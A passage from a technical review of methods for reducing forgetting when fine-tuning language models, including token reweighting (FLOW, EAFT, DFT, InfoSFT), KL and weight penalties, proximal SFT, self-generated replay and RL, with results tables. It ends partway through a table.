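Better evidence on forgetting comes from a method that weights whole answers. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, compute the original model's loss ℓ on each example and give the example the weight

$$w = e^{-\ell/\tau}$$

where τ is the median loss over the dataset. An example at half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, one at the median 0.37, and one at three times the median 0.05. They call the method FLOW. The weights stay fixed throughout training, so the loss doesn't sharpen the model's outputs in the way that DFT does.

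They trained two small models on 395,000 mathematics questions and measured the new-task gain on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For retention they used commonsense questions, MMLU and MBPP. Averaging the changes on those three gives the following picture, in percentage points:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: gain | Gemma 2 2B: other tests | Llama 3.2 3B: gain | Llama 3.2 3B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
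| Ordinary fine-tuning | +38.9 | −5.9 | +40.9 | −11.0 |
| FLOW | +38.1 | −0.5 | +39.6 | −1.6 |
| Penalty on weight changes | +38.4 | −1.7 | +40.9 | −2.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +35.9 | −3.2 | +37.8 | −2.9 |
| Average of original and tuned weights | +28.8 | −0.7 | +31.0 | −1.5 |

FLOW gained about a point less than ordinary training but avoided most of the forgetting. On MBPP, the Gemma model fell from 28.4 to 16.8 with ordinary training but only to 26.8 with FLOW. The gains were large and nearly equal under both methods, so FLOW didn't reduce forgetting simply by failing to learn. However, a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their original values did nearly as well without taking the difficulty of any example into account. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing the weights less, by whatever method.

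One further comparison favours the weighting itself. With LoRA on the Gemma model, adding FLOW raised the scores on all three other tests, with MMLU rising from 44.3 to 47.7. These gains can't come from learning less, because the GSM8K score also rose, from 60.4 to 61.5.

The weighting lowers performance on the new task more when that task is further from what the model knows. Sanyal and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier, on six new sets of images. Its accuracy on the original images fell from 79.0% to 36.9% with ordinary training, but only to 76.1% with FLOW. Its average accuracy on the new sets was 91.8% with ordinary training and 86.3% with FLOW. A possible explanation comes from their analysis of a linear model, in which the weights slow learning mainly along the line from the old solution to the new one. The model therefore stops partway between them, much as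 if someone had averaged the two.

### Confident conflicts

A token can have a low probability because the model spreads probability over many tokens or because it puts most of it on a different one. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that forgetting comes mostly from tokens of the second kind, which they call confident conflicts. Their example is a training answer that contains "truncated icosahedron" where the model strongly predicts "ball".

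To test this, they masked the tokens that fell in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. Forgetting on their benchmarks nearly disappeared. They then replaced the mask with a gradual weight. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the entropy of the model's prediction, computed over its 20 likeliest tokens and divided by log 20, the largest value it could take:

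$$L = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\log 20} \log p_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} P_t(v) \log P_t(v)$$

An invented pair of predictions shows how this differs from DFT:

| | Sure of something else | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the example token | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probabilities of the other tokens | 0.98 and 0.01 | eleven at 0.09 each |
| Cross-entropy | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| DFT weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 0.11 | 2.43 |
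| EAFT weight | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Largest downward push on another token's logit | 0.98 | 0.09 |

DFT gives almost no weight to either token, while EAFT keeps most of the learning signal from the second. The last row of the table suggests why a confident conflict might do more harm. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the example token's logit up by 0.99 in both cases. In a conflict, nearly all of the matching downward push falls on one token that was a reasonable prediction, while in the other case it is spread over eleven tokens.

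Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger model. Each cell below gives the change in the mathematics average, then the change in the average of three general tests (MMLU, a test of following instructions, and a Chinese test of working out what pronouns refer to):

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +1.1 / −4.6 | +22.7 / −3.2 | +5.6 / −6.0 |
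| DFT | −4.8 / −3.0 | +11.5 / −4.1 | +1.9 / −8.4 |
| FLOW | +0.9 / −2.0 | +21.6 / −2.4 | +5.9 / −5.2 |
| EAFT | +1.0 / −1.0 | +21.7 / −1.1 | +4.9 / −3.9 |

On two of the three models, DFT learned less and forgot more than plain SFT, so giving surprising tokens less weight is not enough by itself to protect other abilities. EAFT forgot least on every model. Its result on the 32-billion-weight model is the most persuasive, because its gain there was large and nearly equal to SFT's.

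Qwen3-4B had little to learn, and most of SFT's forgetting came from the Chinese pronoun test, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5, while MMLU fell by only 0.6 points. The paper's experiments on other subjects have the same weakness. Medical training lowered a Qwen3-4B model's scores on the general tests by 4.8 points with SFT and 1.6 with EAFT, but each method improved the medical average by only about a point. Training on tool use lowered the general scores by 6.3 points with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT, and improved tool use by only 0.9 and 0.3 points.

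### The cost of ignoring surprises

People fine-tune a model mostly to make it do something it doesn't already do, and the tokens that carry the new behaviour are likely to be surprising. A loss that gives surprising tokens less weight could therefore keep the model from learning that behaviour. The puzzle results above are an extreme case, but there are more ordinary ones.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues themselves found a case where DFT did worse than SFT. When they trained a model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that DFT tends to reinforce the model's existing predictions, and recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

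Discarding confident conflicts entirely can also hurt performance. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the mathematics average was 65.6, compared with 69.3 with EAFT's gradual weights and 68.3 before any training. They also warn against using EAFT to correct outdated facts. That task requires overriding the original model's confident predictions, and EAFT will preserve them even when they are wrong.

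New formats cause a similar problem. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 math solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long reasoning between opening and closing markers. Qwen initially gave these markers almost no probability. Two passes of SFT taught it the format and raised its score on problems from the AMC, an American school competition, from 43.7 to 52.4. DFT never taught it the format, and its score fell from 43.7 to 38.1.

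### Which surprises are worth learning?

The usual reply is that surprising tokens are not all alike, so a good objective should treat them differently. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction as Diao and colleagues between an uncertain model and a confident one, and give a reason the confident model may be right. A training answer usually mixes essential reasoning with arbitrary choices of wording and layout, and the model could have worded the same solution in many other ways.

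Their own comparison only weakly supports the entropy-based version of this reply. They trained three models with LoRA on mathematics and measured retention with three general tests. On Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary SFT averaged 20.0 on mathematics and EAFT 19.8, both below the untrained model's 22.0, while DFT reached 34.7. On the general tests, EAFT averaged 48.4, ordinary SFT 48.2 and DFT 45.6. EAFT thus behaved almost exactly like ordinary SFT, while DFT scored far higher on mathematics but 2.6 points lower than ordinary SFT on the general tests. The other two models showed the same pattern in mathematics, but DFT did no worse than ordinary SFT on their general tests.

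These results provide little evidence about forgetting, because the general scores mostly went up. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.9, lower than after any of the training methods. The models also had no instruction training, so even fine-tuning on mathematics may have taught them how to answer test questions. Diao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had more to forget.

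Li, He and colleagues point out that all these methods can strengthen or weaken the push toward the example token but can't reverse it, because their weights can't be negative. They propose finishing ordinary SFT, freezing the result, and then training small gates that can shrink, reverse or amplify the learned change for each token. This raised the mathematics average on Qwen3-4B-Base to 36.6 and left the general average at 48.3. But they trained a separate set of gates for each of 42 ranges of strength and reported the range that scored best on the test benchmarks themselves, so these results probably overstate how well the method works.

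Sabbaghi and colleagues approach the matter through a budget. Allow training to move the model only a limited distance from where it started, measured by KL divergence, and ask which update brings it closest to the experts who wrote the examples. Suppose that experts would use a certain token 30% of the time in some context, and one training example contains it. If the model gives the token 0.05, the ideal update raises it to 0.3. If the model gives it 0.5, the ideal update lowers it. SFT pushes toward 1 in both cases. When q is the model's probability and p* the experts', the ideal strength of the update is proportional to

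$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Nobody knows p* for a given token, so InfoSFT, their method, replaces it with a constant of 0.93, close to the average probability that several models gave to the tokens of their own correct answers. Converting the rule into a weight on the cross-entropy means multiplying by q, and the method sets negative weights to zero:

| Probability of the example token | SFT weight | DFT weight | InfoSFT weight |
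|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.31 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

InfoSFT concentrates on tokens of middling probability and skips those the model has already learned. The weight of a token with probability 0.01, relative to one with probability 0.6, is about three times what it is under DFT. The ideal rule also uses the experts' probability, but InfoSFT replaces that with a constant, so its weights depend only on the model's probability. It therefore can't distinguish useful surprising tokens from arbitrary ones, as the ideal rule could. The proof that InfoSFT beats SFT and DFT also assumes that the model gives every example a probability below about 0.13. Most tokens in a familiar domain are far more likely than that, so the evidence for InfoSFT is mainly experimental.

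That evidence includes a kind of comparison that other papers in this area mostly lack. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,700 chemistry questions with SFT, DFT and InfoSFT, using five learning rates and either one or two passes, for ten models per method. They plotted chemistry accuracy against the average score on programming, instruction following and mathematics. InfoSFT had the best trade-off curve and the highest chemistry score. On 4,000 examples of tool use, whose specialised format is less familiar to the model, InfoSFT again had the better curve, but SFT reached the highest tool-use score, with more forgetting.

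For very unlikely tokens, the order in which losses are used may matter more than the choice of a single loss. InfoSFT alone, like DFT, failed to teach the Qwen model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning format. One pass of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT did teach it, since the format's markers were no longer surprising by the second pass. Of the 30 problems on the harder 2024 AIME, this model solved 15 (50.0%) in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 13 (43.3%) after two passes of SFT. On the AMC problems, two passes of SFT remained slightly ahead, by 52.4 to 50.9.

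## Does holding the model close to its original outputs reduce forgetting?

It can, but the result depends heavily on which text the penalty covers. Penalising drift on the new training examples mainly weakens the fit to those examples. In most tests so far, mild penalties of this kind did not prevent forgetting, and a strong one kept the model from learning its task. Penalising drift on other text, including text that the original model wrote, has worked much better.

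### Penalties on the weights

Early work tried to hold the weights in place rather than the outputs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which attaches a kind of spring to each weight:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here θ* denotes the weights after the old task, λ the overall strength of the penalty, and F how strongly the penalty resists changes to each weight. F comes from the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs on the old task. Near a minimum of the old loss, F equals the second derivative of that loss, so each term estimates how much the old loss rises when one weight moves. A plain L2 penalty uses the same value of F for every weight.

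Suppose a model has two weights with Fisher information F = 10 and F = 0.1, and a new task requires their sum to rise by 1. Penalizing changes to both weights equally moves each by 0.5, which raises the old loss by about 1.26. EWC, which scales each weight's penalty by F, moves the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.99, which raises the old loss by only 0.05.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on the same digits with the pixels of every image shuffled in a fixed way, and then on another shuffle. With no penalty, the network forgot the earlier versions. An L2 penalty protected the first version but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new versions without forgetting the old ones. A replication of the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke,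 Quadri and colleagues, 2025), also found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly slower learning.

Plain penalties have done better on language models. In Sanyal and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a penalty on weight changes removed most of the forgetting while barely reducing how much the model learned. One likely reason is that a pretrained language model needs only a small change to get better at school mathematics, whereas a network trained on images with shuffled pixels has to relearn the layout of the whole image.

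### Why a penalty on outputs softens the target

In Learning without Forgetting (2016), Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem penalised changes in a network's outputs. Before training, they recorded the old network's responses to the new task's images. They then trained the network to keep giving those responses while it learned the new labels, so they needed no data from the old task.

For a language model, the corresponding penalty is the KL divergence from the base model at each token of the training examples. Let q be the base model's distribution over the next token, p the distribution of the model in training, and y the example token. The loss for that token is

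$$L = -\log p(y) + \lambda \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The part of the sum that contains log q(v) doesn't depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. What remains is a weighted sum of −log p(v), in which each token has the weight λq(v) and the example token has an additional weight of 1. Dividing by the total weight, 1 + λ, gives an ordinary cross-entropy against a new target:

$$r(v) = \frac{\lambda\, q(v) + \mathbf{1}[v = y]}{1 + \lambda}$$

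The bracket equals 1 for the example token and 0 for all others. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* that adding a KL penalty on the training data is therefore the same as training toward a blend of the base model's distribution and the example token. With λ = 1 and a base probability of 0.01, the target for the example token is 1.01/2 = 0.505 instead of 1.

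| Base probability of the example token | Target with no penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.505 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The other tokens share the remaining probability in the same proportions as in the base model.

The penalty has no effect on the first step. The upward push on the example token's logit is (1 + λ)(r(y) − p(y)), which equals 1 − q(y) while p still equals q, the same as under plain cross-entropy. As p(y) rises, the penalty makes the push shrink faster, and it reverses the push if p(y) rises above the blend r(y). The penalty therefore limits how far training raises each training token's probability, whether the token is worth learning or arbitrary.

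In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to any fixed compromise of this kind, because the pull toward the base model persists after the model has usefully moved away from it. They first run ordinary SFT and freeze the result. Then they start again from the base model and train in rounds, each time toward a blend of the current model and the frozen one. After training on synthetic school mathematics or medical calculations, plain SFT lowered performance on other tasks by more than 53%. Their method lowered it by less than 5%, with nearly the same gains on the task being trained.

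Their theory doesn't fully account for this result. Let α be the frozen model's share of each blend. If the model matched every target exactly, after t rounds it would be a blend of the base model and the SFT model, with a base share of (1 − α)^t. At α = 0.3, the base share is 17% after five rounds. Stopping at any round would give a fixed blend of the two models on the training prompts, and continuing long enough would give the SFT model with all its forgetting. The benefit must come from early stopping, from imperfect matching or from how gradual training affects the model's outputs on other prompts.

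### Anchored and proximal fine-tuning

Anchored SFT adds a KL penalty to DFT, the loss that multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the probability the model assigns to that token. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that the model drifts under DFT because examples it already assigns high probability get more weight, which makes them even more likely and reduces the influence of the others.

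They set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.05, which would barely constrain ordinary cross-entropy. A token with a base probability of 0.01 would have a target probability of 0.95. But DFT initially gives that token a weight of only 0.01, a fifth of the penalty's weight, so its target starts at 0.175. As the token becomes more likely, its weight grows and the target rises.

Zhu, Su and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 medical questions and another on 10,000 mathematics solutions, and tested each on its own subject:

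| Method | Medicine (Llama-2-7B) | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 16.8 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0 | 28.8 |

The penalty made a large difference to DFT in medicine, where DFT alone had made the model worse. It did nothing for plain SFT in mathematics and erased SFT's small gain in medicine. With 100,000 medical questions, DFT alone reached 38.1 and the penalty added only 1.9 points. All of these scores measure learning, and Zhu, Su and colleagues say they did not systematically analyse which abilities a model may lose under their method.

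The penalty also increases memory use, because training requires the base model's probabilities at every token. Keeping a second copy of Llama-2-7B raised it from 39 to 88 gigabytes. With LoRA, one copy is enough, since switching off the small trained addition restores the base model. The LoRA version used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5 in medicine.

The software company Writer has used anchored SFT on a much larger model. In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) describe making Palmyra x6 by training GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, on a small set of synthetic tool-use transcripts with λ = 0.1. They tried plain SFT on an earlier base model but publish no scores for it, and their capability benchmarks mostly compare Palmyra x6 with Writer's previous default model and with competitors. One comparison with the base model uses TruthfulQA, which tests whether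 a model resists common misconceptions. Palmyra x6 scored 80.6% and GLM-5.2 scored 81.5%. This result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because other training choices may also have limited forgetting. Du and colleagues made only one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.0000005, and many of the transcripts came from a model attempting the tasks itself with hints, which made them less surprising than an expert's text would be.

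Proximal SFT limits the speed of change instead of the destination. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, adapted it from PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. For each example token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

where the denominator is the token's probability under a recent copy of the model, and "clip" replaces values outside the given range with the nearest end of it. Once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, the token has no gradient until training refreshes the copy. With ε = 0.28, as in the main experiments, a token at 0.01 can rise to about 0.013 before its gradient vanishes, and it needs about 16 such stages to pass 0.5. A token at 0.9 never meets the limit.

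Because the copy moves along with the model, nothing keeps the model close to where it began. Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that the score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 11.3 to 13.0 when they kept the copy fixed at the base model, but reached 22.5 when they refreshed it every four steps.

In their main comparison, they trained two instruction-tuned models on long mathematics solutions and averaged six mathematics tests and seven others:

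| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B: other tests | Llama 3.1 8B: mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 59.9 | 20.1 | 52.7 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 47.1 | 57.4 | 34.5 | 49.3 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 35.9 | 59.3 |

The KL penalty lowered both averages on both models. Proximal SFT scored about a point lower than SFT in mathematics but ended above the base model on the other tests. Much of its advantage came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where Qwen's score fell from 73.9 to 54.4 with SFT but only to 73.0 with proximal SFT. Adding a preliminary phase of ordinary SFT raised the mathematics average to 48.2 but lowered the IFEval score to 55.1, so the clipped updates did not undo the damage from the first phase.

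However, SFT ran at 20 times the learning rate of proximal SFT. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues cut SFT's rate to a quarter, it scored 68.9 on IFEval and lost less than a point on each of two AIME tests. That recovered about three-quarters of the loss. Proximal SFT, at a somewhat higher rate than before, scored 71.3 on IFEval and did slightly better on both AIME tests. It therefore seems to keep some advantage, but a much smaller one than the main comparison suggests.

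### A test with coding agents

Li, Liang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these objectives in October 2026. They used transcripts of a software agent, a model that reads code, runs commands and edits files over many turns. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on 1,000 transcripts and measured learning on 89 problems from SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. For retention, they used graduate-level science questions (GPQA), tool-use tasks (BFCL) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Drift is the average KL divergence from the base model on 120 transcripts outside the training set. The averages of the three retention tests below follow from the published counts:

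| Method | Bugs fixed (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Programming (of 120) | Average of the three retention tests | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 60.6% | 0 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 52.4% | 0.073 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 51.6% | 0.043 |
| Proximal SFT | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 | 60.1% | 0.003 |
| Uniform weak fitting | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 62.6% | 0.006 |
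| Turn-by-turn fitting | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 60.7% | 0.008 |

The KL penalty cut drift by 41%, from 0.073 to 0.043, but retention was no better than with SFT. The average across all four tests, including the bug fixes, fell by 5.9 points with the penalty and by 4.7 without it. This result differs from other work, which has found that forgetting tracks KL divergence from the base model.

Proximal SFT forgot far less than SFT or the KL penalty, but it also learned the least of the three. The model trained with it fixed one fewer bug than it had before fine-tuning. Li, Liang and colleagues ran proximal SFT on its published schedule, with a fiftieth of the other methods' learning rate and three times as many steps, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of clipping.

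Li, Liang and colleagues conclude that a fixed KL penalty reduces drift without reliably preserving capability. Their own control experiment suggests a narrower conclusion about weak penalties. The penalty had λ = 0.1, so the target probability for even a very surprising token was 0.91. The control, uniform weak fitting, used a loss of 0.35 parts cross-entropy and 0.65 parts KL divergence, which is the same objective with λ = 1.86. At that strength, the penalty preserved the average score on the retention tests, although science fell by 11 questions and programming rose by 12. But the model did not learn the task, and it fixed four fewer bugs than before training.

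The blended target may explain this. Suppose the base model gave an example token a probability of 0.01 and its own top token 0.98. With uniform weak fitting, the target is 0.36 for the example token and 0.64 for the original top token, so a model that matched the target exactly would still usually produce the original top token.

Li, Liang and colleagues propose turn-by-turn fitting, which uses the same kind of blend but varies the example token's share between turns of the transcript. Before training, the frozen base model scores each turn's tokens twice, once with only the preceding text and once with an added hint about the agent's action in that turn. Each turn's share is the total rise in probability from the hint, counting only tokens whose probability rises, divided by the largest possible rise.

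An invented turn has three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85 with the hint. The first two probabilities rise by 0.4 and 0.2, and the largest possible total rise is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4, so the share is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. The target for the first token is 0.2 + 0.43 × 0.8 = 0.54. If the hint makes a turn much more predictable, most of its surprise came from the choice of action, and the model trains on it strongly. If the turn stays surprising, the writer's style is the more likely cause, and the model stays near its original distribution. The base model's predictions with the hint are used only to compute the share and are never part of the training targets.

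The average share over the training tokens was about 0.35, so uniform weak fitting used that value everywhere. The two methods fitted held-out transcripts about equally well and caused similarly little drift, but turn-by-turn fitting fixed 59 bugs, while uniform fitting fixed 50. This is some evidence that choosing where to apply the pressure well matters as much as reducing it.

The evidence is limited, though. With 89 problems, the sampling error on a score near 60% is about five percentage points, or four to five problems. SFT's gain of five bugs could therefore be luck, and the nine-bug gap between turn-by-turn and uniform fitting isn't decisive either. Li, Liang and colleagues also used only one random seed, and both of their models have about four billion weights.

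The learning was clearer on the second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained on 4,992 transcripts. The number of fixed bugs rose from 18 to 31 with SFT and to 27 with turn-by-turn fitting. The average on the retention tests fell from 64.6% to 52.2% with SFT, but only to 64.0% with turn-by-turn fitting. However, this model had no uniform control, and the version with the KL penalty trained for only about a fifth as many steps as SFT, so the experiment can't show whether the smaller drop came from careful placement or from weaker fitting in general.

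### Penalising drift on other text

Penalising drift on coding transcripts affects the model's answers to science questions only through the shared weights. To protect those answers, it makes more sense to penalise drift on science text, or on a broad sample of everything the model used to do. Marek and colleagues took this approach in *Forgetting in Language Models*, using ordinary cross-entropy on the new data and a KL penalty on replayed text.

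The blended target no longer limits learning when the two parts of the loss cover different text. Marek and colleagues used λ = 10 in several experiments. If a penalty of that strength were applied to the new data, the target for a token with base probability 0.01 would be only 0.10. Applying the penalty to replayed text instead leaves that token's target at 1, and a model with enough capacity can satisfy both parts of the loss.

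Developers often lack the original training data, but a language model can write a substitute. If the frozen base model generates the replay text, the expected cross-entropy on it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(q)$$

where q is now the base model's distribution over whole texts, and H(q) is its entropy, which doesn't depend on the weights in training. Ordinary training on the model's own old text therefore has the same expected gradient as a KL penalty. The explicit penalty is less noisy, because at each position it uses the base model's full distribution instead of one sampled token.

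In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues taught a model with two million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Without replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When it replayed examples it had generated before each new task, it forgot nothing. They then pretrained a 205-million-weight model on general web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. A KL penalty on replayed text led to the least forgetting, whether the text came from the original data or from the model. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and, in this experiment, forgot more.

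In the test closest to ordinary practice, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker for the beginning of a text, this model produced text much like pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical article, a retelling of Cinderella and some Python code. A KL penalty on such text almost eliminated forgetting, and so did one on pretraining text from OLMo 3, a different model. But training on the OLMo text with plain cross-entropy caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy made the model learn an unfamiliar body of text on top of Verilog, whereas the KL penalty only discouraged changes to its predictions.

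All three tests of forgetting in the Verilog experiment use fixed answer options, so they could have missed damage to longer answers. In Joshi and colleagues' bar-exam experiments, scores on such tests fell far less than scores on free-form answers.

### Capacity and optimisation

Marek and colleagues separate two reasons why forgetting can persist even with replay. To study one of them, capacity, they trained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish under penalties of varying strength. A model with six million weights pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but a model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Under strong penalties, small or heavily pretrained models never reached the target loss on Spanish. For models near their capacity, then, the penalty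 determines whether they forget what they learned earlier or fail to learn the new task.

Marek and colleagues found that raising the learning rate made even models with spare capacity forget more, in runs that ended at the same Spanish loss. That part of the forgetting comes from optimisation. Lower rates avoided much of it but needed proportionally more steps. They report that replay, which mixes old and new text in each batch, avoids this trade-off by letting a model train quickly at a high rate and still keep most of its English.

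The result matters because it contradicts the idea that forgetting less requires learning less or training longer. So far, the evidence comes only from models with six million weights. Production models have thousands of times as many, but developers pretrain many smaller models for a very long time, and nobody has measured how much spare capacity those models have.

### What self-replay leaves unprotected

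Self-generated replay has to cover the right abilities, but no developer has a full list of what a model can do. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether replaying a few known tasks protects others. They had the frozen model write questions and answers for four tasks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday situations and yes-or-no reading questions. They mixed these into the new training data, trained on all of it with ordinary cross-entropy, and tested the trained model on four other tasks not included in the replay.

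When Qwen3-4B learned to classify the stance of Chinese texts, all methods gained about the same amount (27.7 to 27.9 points), so their forgetting can be compared directly. The average score on the four held-out tasks fell by 4.3 points with SFT and by 4.0 with replay of a single task. It rose by 1.1 points with self-generated replay of all four tasks, and by 0.9 with real examples of them. The number of tasks replayed mattered much more than whether the examples were real.

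However, the held-out tasks were similar to the replayed ones. They included another set of school mathematics problems and two more tests of everyday reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about less similar abilities. After medical training, self-generated replay raised the held-out average at all three model sizes, but at each size the score on at least one task fell, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Of the questions each model had answered correctly before, the model with four billion weights now got 4% wrong and the one with 0.6 billion got 11% wrong.

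If the amount of training is fixed, replay also takes the place of new examples. Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with self-generated replay. The worst loss on a held-out task fell from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the medical gain also fell, from 1.2 to 0.5. Both gains are small and come from two runs, and the held-out loss may have been smaller partly because the model had less medical training.

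Models were not reliably good at choosing which tasks to protect. When the largest model was given a description of the coming medical training and chose two of the four tasks, it kept 95.7% of its previously correct answers on the held-out tasks, compared with 92.9% when the tasks were chosen at random. The smaller models chose no better than chance. In a single trial, Cho and colleagues let a 1.7-billion-weight model propose new tasks for replay. It got worse at medicine and at all four held-out tasks, and its score on one set of mathematics problems fell from 78.3% to 19.5%. Part of that fall was due to formatting, because the scoring program found no valid number in 303 of the model's 512 answers after training, up from 92 before.

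Neither replay study tested whether the models still refused dangerous requests. Text like the Cinderella story and the Python code contains few refusals, so penalizing changes to the model's outputs on such text may do little to preserve refusals.

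## Why does training on a model's own outputs often forget less?

A model already gives its own outputs a fair probability, so learning from the better ones usually changes it only modestly. This is the leading explanation for why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than SFT, and experiments support much of it. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that how far a model moves from its starting point determines how much it forgets. Poorly chosen training settings also account for some of SFT's forgetting, since Joshi and colleagues found that SFT nearly matches self-distillation when tuned for both gain and retention.

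### The KL law

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. Their RL algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they used no KL penalty. For SFT, they used the same prompts with correct answers from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics.

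As RL improved the language models on a new task, their average score on six older benchmarks barely changed. When SFT improved them on the new task, that average fell. The trade-off was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a large drop in the average. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT. The learning rates used for RL and SFT covered overlapping ranges, so a lower learning rate alone does not explain why RL caused less forgetting.

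Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where π₀ is the base model and π the fine-tuned one. A developer can compute this without any data from old tasks, because the prompts all come from the new task.

The law was worked out on a toy problem small enough for about 500 runs per method. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. It gave the parity by naming any digit that shared it, so an image of a 4 had five correct answers. The network was then trained further on parity alone, and forgetting was measured on the clothing task. In one version of SFT, every even digit was labeled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, even digits were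 labeled 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity.

The two SFT versions had different trade-off curves, but when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). With the arguments of the KL swapped, R² was 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, the fit to KL had an R² of 0.71.

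If KL governs forgetting, SFT should forget little when its labels are correct and as close to the base model as possible. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the fully correct distribution with the lowest KL from the base network and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels gave a better trade-off than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off, so the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm in this toy problem.

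### Which correct answer does training favour?

Suppose a base model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.2, and a wrong answer 0.4. Many new distributions would be right every time:

| New distribution | First correct answer | Second correct answer | KL(new ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|---|
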